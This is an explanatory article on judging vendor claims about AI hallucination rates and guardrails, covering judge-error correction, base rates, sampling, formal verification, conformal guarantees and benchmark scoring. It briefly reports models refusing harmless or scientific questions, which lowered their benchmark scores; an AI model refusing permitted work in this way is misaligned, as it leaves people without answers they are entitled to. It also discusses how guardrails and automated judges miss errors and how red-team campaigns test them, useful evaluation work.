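Few vendors can pay doctors to read 600,000 notes, and many instead use an automated judge, an AI model that grades another model's outputs. A judge's sensitivity is the share of bad outputs it flags, equivalent to a guardrail's detection rate. Its specificity is the share of good outputs it passes.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 checks 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) contain a hallucination. It would flag 160 of those 200, along with 3% of the 9,800 good outputs, which is another 294. With 454 outputs flagged, the product's measured hallucination rate would be 4.5%, more than double the true rate, and nearly two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

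In general,

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, the formula gives (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 / 0.77, which is 2% again. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

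Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that the raw score can be too high or too low. This judge makes a product look worse than it is when the true rate is below 13%, and better when it is above. It also makes differences between rates look smaller. If a vendor halved its hallucination rate from 2% to 1%, its score would fall only from 4.5% to 3.8%, so good vendors have a commercial reason to make the correction.

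The correction is accurate only if the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity are, and those come from outputs that people have also graded. When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on specificity. If the judge's true specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the same observed 4.5% would imply a true rate of 0.7%, and at 0.98 it would imply 3.3%. If people have graded 1,000 good outputs and 100 bad ones to measure the judge, the corrected rate is 2%, with a margin of about 1.5 points either way by the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use.

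Having people grade 1,100 randomly chosen outputs, without using the judge at all, would give a better estimate of 2% plus or minus about 0.8 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found the same when judges predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. None of the seven judges they tried beat spending the whole labelling budget on people, though one did on an easier benchmark. A judge helps most when good and bad outputs are about equally common, but a vendor advertising a low error rate is claiming that bad outputs are rare.

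Published calibration sets are often smaller than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and judged 91 of the 94 others not similar, much like the judge above. The study then corrected the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. A result of 91 out of 94 is consistent with a specificity from about 91% to 99%. That range may be tolerable when similar pairs are common, but it would be too wide to measure a 2% error rate.

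The correction also assumes that the judge is equally reliable on everything it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this using the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. One judge scored 0.64 on a model's maths answers but 0.18 on its biology answers, and 0.53 on a second model's biology answers. In one comparison, reusing a single calibration for both models put the worse one ahead, with a confidence interval that made the result look conclusive. A vendor therefore has to recalibrate its judge whenever it changes the underlying model, and calibrate it separately on a competitor's outputs before claiming to outperform that competitor.

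*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test for pass-or-fail claims such as "under 2%" that corrects the threshold instead of the measured rate. With the judge above, a true rate of 2% corresponds to a measured rate of 4.5%, so the product's measured rate has to be far enough below 4.5% to cover the uncertainty.

The judge's flags alone cannot measure a rate of 1 in 100,000, because about 3,000 of them would be false for every real error. But the judge can reduce the number of outputs people have to read. If it catches 80% of errors, the vendor needs 375,000 outputs, and people would read only the 11,000 or so that it flags. If they confirm no errors, the claim holds. This is expensive but feasible for a company that has already produced a million summaries. The 80% figure is the weak point, because the vendor would have to show that the judge catches severe errors at that rate and has very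 few real ones to test it on.

### Rare harm and false alarms

To predict how a guardrail will perform in use, a buyer needs its two error rates and the base rate, which is the share of prompts that are harmful. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would catch 950 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless prompts.

| | Blocked | Let through |
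|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful prompts | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 acceptable prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The filter misses 50 harmful prompts and blocks 9,990 acceptable ones. Of everything it blocks, less than 9% is harmful.

On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 acceptable prompts, the same filter would block 475 harmful prompts and five acceptable ones, so its vendor could truthfully report that 99% of the prompts it blocked were harmful. Detection and false positive rates from the test also apply in real use if the prompts are similar, but the share of blocks that are correct depends on how many of the prompts are harmful. If 1% of the buyer's prompts were harmful instead of 0.1%, about half the blocks would be correct.

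When harm is very rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. *The First Positive* (2022) works through a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, every positive result is real. With one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are real. Also lowering the detection rate from 100% to 90% reduces this only to 4.5%. A vendor might report no false alarms in 13,000 acceptable prompts, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. At that rate, if harmful prompts were as rare as the condition, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

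### "Up to" figures and averages

The FTC tested how buyers understand "up to" by showing some people an advertisement for windows "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills, and others a version without "up to". According to Consumerist's *Study* (2012), 45.6% of those who saw the "up to" version thought it promised 47%, compared with 58.3% of those who saw the other. The FTC concluded that advertisers should be able to show that customers are likely to get the maximum under normal circumstances. Its settlements with five window companies required proof that "all or almost all" customers would get it, but Arnold & Porter's *What is the FTC "Up To"?* (2012) notes that the agency limited this stricter wording to those companies. Under the general standard, a vendor whose filter "blocks up to 88% of harmful content" should be able to show that it is likely to block about 88% for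 an ordinary customer.

The highest of several test scores tends to overstate even a product's best performance. If a filter catches exactly 80% of harmful prompts in each of ten categories, and a vendor tests each category with 50 prompts, chance will push some scores above 80% and some below, and the highest will average about 88%. The vendor could then advertise "up to 88%" even though no category has a true rate that high. Retesting the highest-scoring category on new prompts would expose the problem.

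An average can hide a category in which a filter performs poorly. A filter that catches 98%, 97%, 96% and 95% of prompts in four categories but only 54% in a fifth, such as self-harm, averages 88%. A school that bought it mainly to catch messages about self-harm would be misled by the average and would need separate figures for each category. Kaur asks testers to report clean results by category, and argues that what such a result can establish depends on the category's harm rate and the sample size. The rule of three also applies to each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If 3,000 of a vendor's 300,000 clean notes concern children, the vendor has shown a rate below 1 in 100,000 overall but only below 1 in 1,000 for children.

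### Independence and representative samples

All the sample sizes above assume that each check is independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next. Notes from the same doctor share an accent, a specialty and a microphone, so their errors tend to occur together. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for this in herds of cows by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number sampled from each group and ρ measures how alike a group's members are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different groups) to 1 (identical). With 25 notes per doctor and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, so a claim that needed 300,000 notes now needs about a million. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation when the test has found no errors, though the required sample certainly increases. Sampling more doctors, with fewer notes from each,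 reduces the total number of notes needed.

Attack tests can violate the assumption that trials are independent. If an expert tries 100 prompts on a guardrail, adjusting each in light of the last, Kaur counts that as one trial, not 100. But one such trial can be strong evidence. Suppose the expert would get through 90% of weak guardrails and 10% of strong ones. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the guardrail is strong by nine. A fixed list of prompts might need thousands of clean results to do the same. To rely on such a result, the vendor has to show that the expert does break guardrails known to be weak, and few developers publish that success rate.

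The formulas also assume that the sample represents real use, which the research abstracts in the Workado case did not. A larger sample doesn't correct for this, so even 300,000 radiology reports without an error put no limit on the error rate in psychiatric notes. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of those queries were ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to measure that difference.

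Replacing the model also restarts the count, so a vendor that reviews 25,000 notes a month needs a year on one version to reach 300,000.

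## Mathematical guarantees and what they cover

Checking 300,000 notes is expensive, and some vendors offer mathematical guarantees instead. Unlike a sample, a proof can cover every possible case, but it establishes only the exact statement proved. A buyer has to compare that statement with the advertised claim.

### From a refund policy to a proof

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, compare a chatbot's answer with a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains the method. Most of the researchers work at Amazon.

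First, a language model turns the policy into formal rules. Suppose an airline offers a refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late. The model creates one variable for the delay and another for the refund, and links them with a rule:

departure delay ≥ 5 hours → refund due

The airline's staff can read the rules in structured English, correct them and try them on test questions, but this review is optional.

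Suppose a customer asks, "My flight left six hours late. Can I get a refund?" and the chatbot says yes. Three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise (departure delay = 6 hours) and a conclusion (refund due). By default, the system reports the text as ambiguous unless all three translations agree in meaning.

A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, then looks for a case in which the rules and the premise hold but the conclusion is false. No such case exists here, so the verdict is "valid". If the rules excluded a refund, the verdict would be "invalid". If they did not settle the question, it would be "satisfiable", and the system would show one situation in which the answer is right and another in which it is wrong.

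The solver can catch mistakes that language models miss. In An and colleagues' main example, a park charges $50, with a low-season price, a discount for seniors and prepaid credits. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that she can't afford a low-season visit, and two of Anthropic's Claude models judged that answer correct. The solver found that if she buys $15 of credits for $9, the visit costs her $35.34 including tax.

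### What the refund proof leaves out

The proof about the late flight covers the translated statement, not the conversation or the airline's intentions. An and colleagues formalised Ryanair's real refund policy and found it unclear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight anyway could claim a refund. If the airline means that she can't, the rule above is missing a condition, and the solver will derive wrong answers from it even though its logic is valid.

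Rules can also miss exceptions. Ryanair's policy first denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists special circumstances, such as being denied boarding. The automatic translation turned each passage into a rule without an exception for the other. When a test answer correctly offered a refund to a passenger denied boarding, the system returned "impossible" because her situation contradicted the rules. That result alerted the reviewers, but if the translation had dropped the later passage, the system would have approved an answer denying her a refund.

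The models can also mistranslate the customer's own words. Suppose she writes that she left four hours late and landed six hours late. If the models enter six hours as the departure delay, the solver will prove that she is due a refund. Using three models catches a mistake that one of them makes but not a mistake they share. The proof also depends on her account being accurate, because nothing in the process checks when the plane left.

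Researchers are working on ways to verify the translation itself. The method in *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a translation if it is logically equivalent to at least one acceptable reading of the original sentence. The certificate still depends on the assumption that the method's linguistic analysis produces only acceptable readings. The method could also certify a translation of an ambiguous sentence like Ryanair's based on a reading the airline never intended.

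### How often a "valid" verdict is right

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" and, in the same sentence, "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". These claims conflict because a proof has no accuracy rate. The 99% must come from testing, and the announcement doesn't identify the test.

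The closest published figure is the 99.4% that An and colleagues report for what they call soundness. They ran 563 answers to questions about policy documents through the system three times each. Of those answers, 377 were valid and 186 were not.

| | Verdict "valid" | Any other verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1,131 checks of valid answers | 169 | 962 |
| 558 checks of other answers | 10 | 548 |

Of the 179 "valid" verdicts, 169 (94.4%) were right. The system gave that verdict to only 14.9% of valid answers. Soundness is 99.4% because it counts the ten wrong approvals as a share of all 1,689 checks, including the 1,510 in which the system approved nothing. A system that never approved an answer would score 100%. Ordinary accuracy was 42.4%.

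An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they defend it on practical grounds. A company running a chatbot wants to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval, and it can rewrite an unapproved answer or pass it to a person. That is a fair reason to report soundness. But a customer service agent who sees a "valid" verdict needs to know how often such verdicts are right. Most readers would also take "99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" to mean that the system recognises nearly all correct answers, when it recognised about one in seven.

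The 94.4% depends on the share of answers that are valid. If the system's error rates stayed the same, about 99.4% of its approvals would be right for a chatbot whose answers were 95% valid, but only about 89% if half were valid. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of runs, because the three runs of each answer are not independent. The ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four answers. The researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, by deleting or swapping conditions, and they caution that real chatbot errors may differ.

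They also tested an automated judge on the same answers, using three runs of a language model that all had to agree. The judge's approvals were right 92.4% of the time, close to the logic-based system's 94.4%. The judge approved more than twice as many valid answers, but it also made 30 wrong approvals, compared with the logic-based system's ten. The logic-based system made fewer wrong approvals mostly because it approved fewer answers overall.

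Those tests used rules that nobody had reviewed. After several hours of human work on the Ryanair rules, the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. This is good evidence that review helps, but the reviewed system approved only 20 answers, and getting all 20 right is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. The reviewers had also kept only about a third of the test questions out of the review.

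Feedback from the solver can make the system more useful. On policies from six businesses, a language model used the solver's explanations to rewrite rejected answers. After three rounds, the share of answers marked "valid" rose from 9% to 46%. These are the system's own verdicts, so the increase doesn't show how many of the newly approved answers were right.

AWS could support the claim that each approved answer follows logically from the customer's formal rules, as translated. To claim that approved answers are correct, AWS would need to measure the error rate of the whole process, including both translations. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised the 99% figure in August, three months before Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) released the first version of their research paper, so the launch claim presumably relied on internal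 tests.

In December 2026 AWS launched Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to control agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight blocks an agent's tool calls, or instructions to other programs, when they break a company's rules. An instruction such as "refund $400 to this booking" is usually already structured, so there is less to mistranslate than in a chatbot's prose. The rules can still have gaps. For example, a limit of $500 per refund would not stop an agent from paying $400 ten times.

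AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for the product by pointing out that small error rates accumulate. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes him as saying that an error rate of 0.1% leaves about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. The same arithmetic applies to Automated Reasoning checks. If they wrongly approve 0.6% of answers, as in An and colleagues' test, the chance of checking 1,000 answers without a wrong approval is below 1%.

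### Calibrating a filter on held-out examples

Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to limit how often a filter makes mistakes, without assuming anything about how the filter works. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI-written medical summaries.

One system for checking summaries of patient records uses a language model to score each sentence from 0 to 1 on how well the record supports it. The system flags every sentence that scores at or below a threshold for a clinician to check. A summary counts as a failure if it contains an unflagged hallucinated sentence. Raising the threshold adds flags, so it can only reduce failures.

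To set the threshold, the researchers hold back a calibration set, a group of summaries whose hallucinated sentences are already labelled. Suppose there are 350 and the target is a failure rate of at most 15%. The system chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(failures + 1) / (350 + 1) ≤ 0.15

which allows up to 51 failures. The added 1 treats the next summary as a failure in advance. If that summary comes from the same source as the other 350, it is equally likely to be any one of the 351. At most 52 of them fail, so the chance that the new one does is no more than 52/351, or 14.8%.

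Bedi and colleagues tested this on five collections of documents, randomly splitting each into calibration and test sets 100 times. Average failure rates ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, all within the target. The system flagged 8–24% of sentences and caught 83–95% of the hallucinated ones.

The guarantee can hold even when the filter is poor. When a small open model did the scoring, the system met its target by flagging every sentence in every summary. A vendor that advertises a conformal guarantee should therefore state how much of the text its product flags.

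### An average over similar documents

The 15% limit is an average over all documents and over possible calibration sets. Suppose a hospital has 900 routine notes with a failure rate of 10% and 100 psychiatric notes with a failure rate of 60%. The overall rate is 15%, so the guarantee holds even though most of the psychiatric notes fail.

The limit also covers only errors as the labels define them, and in this study GPT-5 rather than clinicians supplied the labels. Two clinicians checked 46 of the documents, and the system had flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated. In one collection of consultations, though, GPT-5 had recognised only about half of the sentences the clinicians identified. Of the 15 summaries checked in that collection, 7% counted as failures by GPT-5's labels, compared with 20% and 27% by the clinicians' labels. Fifteen summaries are too few to show that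 the true rate exceeds 15%, but the gap is a reason for a hospital to include clinicians' labels in the calibration set, which the method allows.

Flagging an error doesn't correct it. In a small trial, three clinicians edited 51% of the hallucinated sentences that the system had flagged and 58% of those it hadn't. A guarantee that limits unflagged errors therefore doesn't limit how many errors remain in the finished record.

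Distribution shift voids the guarantee. If the hospital starts treating different patients, or the vendor replaces the model that writes the summaries, a new summary is no longer equally likely to be any one of the 351, so the proof no longer applies. The failure rate may still be acceptable, but it has no proven limit. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated on short hospital discharge records and tested on long ones, the failure rate reached 17.5%.

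A related part of their system looks for important facts that a summary leaves out, and aims to miss no more than 15% of them on average. It did better when applied to different data. The researchers used thresholds set on each of the five collections to test the other four, and the miss rate stayed within the target in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. They attribute this to a wide safety margin in the original settings. These results are useful evidence of robustness, but they come from tests, not from the theorem.

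Recalibration restores the guarantee, but when the researchers switched to other summarising models and recalibrated, the share of sentences flagged as possible hallucinations rose from about 14% to between 37% and 62%.

Guaranteeing a very low failure rate requires a large calibration set even here. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the formula requires at least 99,999 labelled summaries, because it adds 1 to the failure count even if no summary fails. The rule of three requires about three times as many, 300,000, because it gives 95% confidence in the result of a particular test, while a conformal guarantee holds only on average.

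A vendor using this method could truthfully write, "On average, no more than 15% of notes like those in our calibration set contain an unsupported sentence that we haven't flagged." The vendor would also have to say who labelled the errors and when it last recalibrated. A claim of "guaranteed safe summaries" would go far beyond what the theorem guarantees.

### Whether hallucination is avoidable

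Some theoretical results concern what no model can do. The best known is the lower bound on errors by Kalai and his co-authors, which links a model's error rate to how badly it sorts valid statements from errors. The 2025 paper from OpenAI, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives the bound for a pretrained model in full:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting mistakes − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

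For example, a model cannot learn the birthdays of people who never appear in its training text. It therefore sorts right dates from wrong ones about as well as a coin toss, so the first term is close to 1. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is about 0.005. The model must get almost every such birthday wrong, unless δ is large.

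The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how well a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. In the bound, δ is calculated from all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability. It is the difference between the model's total probability for these statements and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

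A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound. Such a model puts all its probability on a response that seldom appears in ordinary text, so δ is close to 1 and the lower bound is about zero. The authors conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. As a counterexample to the claim that it is inevitable for all language models, they describe a system with a database of fixed questions and a calculator. It answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and responds to everything else with "I don't know".

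The definition of hallucination also limits what these theorems prove. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a sentence that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Results in that framework concern departures from a source, which may not matter to a buyer worried about false statements.

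A vendor can correctly say that no theorem rules out its "hallucination-free" product, but the theorem doesn't support the claim either. The database never hallucinates because it repeats stored answers, whereas a legal research tool writes new sentences about cases and must detect the wrong ones before it can withhold them. AWS's system shows how hard this is, since it withheld approval from 85% of valid answers and still approved some wrong ones.

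The claim is more plausible the more the product works like a database. Software can look up every citation in an answer and delete any without a matching document. If the lookup works and the database is sound, the remaining citations all refer to real documents, which is the narrow reading of LexisNexis's "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Vendors still need test results to back the broader reading, that each case supports the sentence citing it.

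The claim that hallucinations can never be eliminated is also too broad. It is true of calibrated base models, and of every model if "I don't know" counts as an error, as it does for Xu and colleagues. It is probably also true in practice of an assistant that people expect to answer anything. According to OpenAI's paper, searching for sources doesn't remove the problem, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. But a company can build a narrow product that declines most questions, and some customers would prefer it.

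Vendors may also use the impossibility claim as an excuse. If a product invents a source in 5% of its answers, a theorem about pretrained models doesn't explain why the rate is 5% rather than 0.5%. The bound applies to the model before post-training, retrieval and guardrails, and most of what a customer pays for is added after pretraining.

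## Benchmark tests of hallucination and of guardrails

A vendor without a proof or a large set of checked notes can still cite a benchmark score. Benchmarks allow comparisons that a vendor's private tests don't, because anyone can put the same questions to several products. But a score supports an advertised claim only if the questions, grading and product settings resemble what the buyer will get.

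### How researchers build a benchmark

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes each step in building a Google benchmark of questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote several hundred questions and kept those that at least one of five AI models got wrong at least once in four tries. They wrote close variants of each question, then gave the originals to four people and dropped any that fewer than three could answer. Finally, they audited the remaining 251 groups of questions for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults, and threw out 115. That left 136 groups of four, or 544 questions.

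Nearly half the groups that had passed every earlier check failed the audit. Other benchmarks still contain such faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely quoted set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly could have scored as little as 84%. The study chose problems that need several steps of reasoning, so the share of faults elsewhere in the exam may differ. On questions like these, though, a lead of three or four points could come from errors in the answer key.

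Grading adds its own errors. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare each response with the reference answer. They then used Claude Fable 5.2 to review the responses marked wrong, and it classified about 3% of them as possibly right. They describe no similar review of the responses marked right, so the check doesn't show how many wrong answers Gemini marked right.

Selecting questions that models fail helps to separate good models from better ones, but the resulting scores are not everyday error rates. A model that gets 3% of these questions wrong may make mistakes far less often on ordinary questions, or more often if a customer's work is harder.

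### From a score to an advertisement

A benchmark score applies only to the product version and conditions tested. For example, customers can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning costs more. On the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% at its highest reasoning setting and 35% at a low one. If a vendor advertised the higher score but ran its product on the low setting, the score would be accurate but would not describe the configuration its customers use.

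Benchmarks can also change. When the testing company Artificial Analysis updated its benchmark of factual knowledge in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. An advertisement that compares one product's score on the old version with another's on the new version therefore doesn't show which product performs better.

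Refusals can move a model from the top of a benchmark ranking to the middle. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that decline some scientific questions, and customers can choose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those instead. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 with this fallback on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two models together scored 93.18% and ranked second. With the refused questions counted as failures, the score was 55.56% and the rank was 94th. Which score is relevant to a buyer depends on whether the buyer's system uses the fallback.

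Most of these leaderboards also test models rather than the products customers buy. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no search tools and no instructions beyond the question. A legal research service built on one of those models adds a database, its own instructions and filters, any of which could make the answers better or worse. The model's rank is therefore weak evidence for a claim about the service. To support that claim, the vendor would need a test of the finished product.

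### Recalled facts and supplied documents

Some hallucination benchmarks ask questions that a model must answer from memory. Others give the model a document and check whether its answer contains only information from that document. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Google's FACTS benchmark tests both abilities, along with web search and image description. Gemini 3 Pro led that benchmark with 68.8%, but this score combined all four abilities and so was not the accuracy rate for any one of them. A hospital choosing note-taking software would want the score for staying within a document, since the software doesn't need to answer questions from memory.

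The main current leaderboard for recalled facts is AA-Omniscience. The first version, described on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An AI agent generated them from academic and industry sources. The results are relevant to a chatbot that answers from memory, but much less relevant to a product that retrieves documents first, because a model that knows little law may still summarise a judgment faithfully, and one that knows a lot may add details the judgment doesn't contain.

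Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has run a leaderboard since 2023 that tests how faithfully models summarise documents. A detector estimates how many of the summaries contain something the document doesn't support. Vectara later replaced the documents with a set it called "larger, more robust, and significantly more challenging". A vendor that compared its rate on the old documents with a competitor's rate on the new ones would probably look better because of the change in documents alone.

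A related leaderboard uses FaithJudge, an automated judge that refers to examples people have already marked. The leaderboard covers answers to questions and descriptions of data as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates for a selection of models from that time, ranging from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model in the same family as Flash, did slightly worse at 6.65%, so a vendor can't assume that moving to a stronger model will make its summaries more faithful.

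A model can do well on a faithfulness test without being useful. A summary that copies the first sentence of a document contains no hallucinations, but it may leave out everything the reader needs. One legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, grades usefulness and faithfulness together. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the benchmark has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law, and three automated judges grade each piece of work against a list of requirements. Work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Buyers comparing Harvey with its competitors should bear in mind that the tasks come from Harvey, which sells legal AI.

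### How scoring "I don't know" changes the ranking

Because benchmarks that count only right answers encourage guessing, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* to penalise wrong guesses but not abstentions. The leaderboard reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The hallucination rate is

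wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so it doesn't count correct answers.

Two of Anthropic's models show how much the choice of measure matters. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, but also a higher hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5. The published rates imply these results for every 1,000 questions:

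| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 654 | 672 |
| Wrong | 220 | 238 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 126 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Net score | 43 | 43 |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |

Fable 5.1 gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones than Fable 5, so its accuracy and hallucination rate are both higher and its net score is the same. Fable 5 is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as it might in a pharmacy, while Fable 5.1 is better if a wrong answer does little harm, as when someone is collecting ideas to check later. A net score that weights right and wrong answers equally rewards guessing whenever a model is more likely to be right than wrong.

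The model answered 23.8% of the questions wrongly, but its "hallucination rate" was 72.6%, which a buyer could misread as the share of its answers that were false.

On the version of the leaderboard introduced in October, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference means that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8%. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, by an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, and models this small can't store many facts, so they must have reached such low rates mainly by declining to answer.

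A vendor could therefore advertise "the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience" for a product that answers very few questions, and a competitor could advertise "the most accurate model" for one that guesses when it is unsure. Buyers could judge both claims if they knew what share of questions each product answered correctly, answered incorrectly and left unanswered.

### Checking hallucination detectors against people

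Many faithfulness scores come from an automated detector, so their reliability depends on how well the detector agrees with human graders. Detectors that do well on everyday text can do badly in a specialist field. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) tested detectors on expert-labeled summaries of patient-clinician conversations and found that general-purpose ones performed poorly.

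The study used two kinds of error. Natural hallucinations arose when a model summarised a conversation in the ordinary way. These are rare and unpredictable, which makes them expensive to collect, so the researchers also created artificial errors. They did this by removing facts from a conversation that had already been summarised, which left some statements in the summary unsupported. A detector's score on the artificial errors did not reliably predict its score on natural ones.

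This supports the view that a guardrail for drug doses needs testing on mistakes a model actually made. A vendor that reports a detection rate should also say whether it planted the errors in its test. Planted errors are still useful for development. The researchers used them to build their own detectors, which worked well on natural hallucinations.

Even a comparison with human judgments can mislead if the detector was given the answers. FaithJudge uses people's comments on summaries of the same document as examples, and its developers tested how its detection rate and false alarms changed as they added more. The ten-example test included the comments on the summary being graded, so they marked that result with an asterisk. A vendor that quoted the figure without this caveat would be citing a test in which the detector had access to the answer.

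Agreement between two automated judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the models' wrong answers by cause, then had Gemini 4 Carbon repeat the work. The two chose the same cause 84% of the time. Researchers often correct such figures for luck with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

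The kappa was 0.81, which is high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and the researchers checked only some of the labels by hand, so they call the resulting percentages approximate. A model's labels can differ greatly from human judgments, as they did when clinicians disagreed with GPT-5's labels in the study of medical summaries by Bedi and colleagues.

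### Right once and right every time

Most benchmark scores measure how often a model is right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how consistently models are right. They ran each question six times on 18 models and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The difference between models also grew on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%). About 4 points of that came from Opus 5.5 refusing harmless questions, which the researchers counted as failures.

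If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

A common safeguard is to ask a model the same question twice and compare the answers, as Kalai and colleagues did. This can catch intermittent errors, but not errors the model makes every time.

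The benchmark does not test hallucination. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers, and only 8% came from a model accepting a false premise or answering the familiar version of a question that the researchers had altered. People make mistakes on these tasks too, and one person working alone got 91% of the original questions right. The results bear on vendors' claims because customers use a product repeatedly. A firm that reads "97% accurate" may expect a product that has succeeded at a routine task once to handle it reliably, but a score from single tries doesn't support that expectation.

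### What a guardrail test should measure

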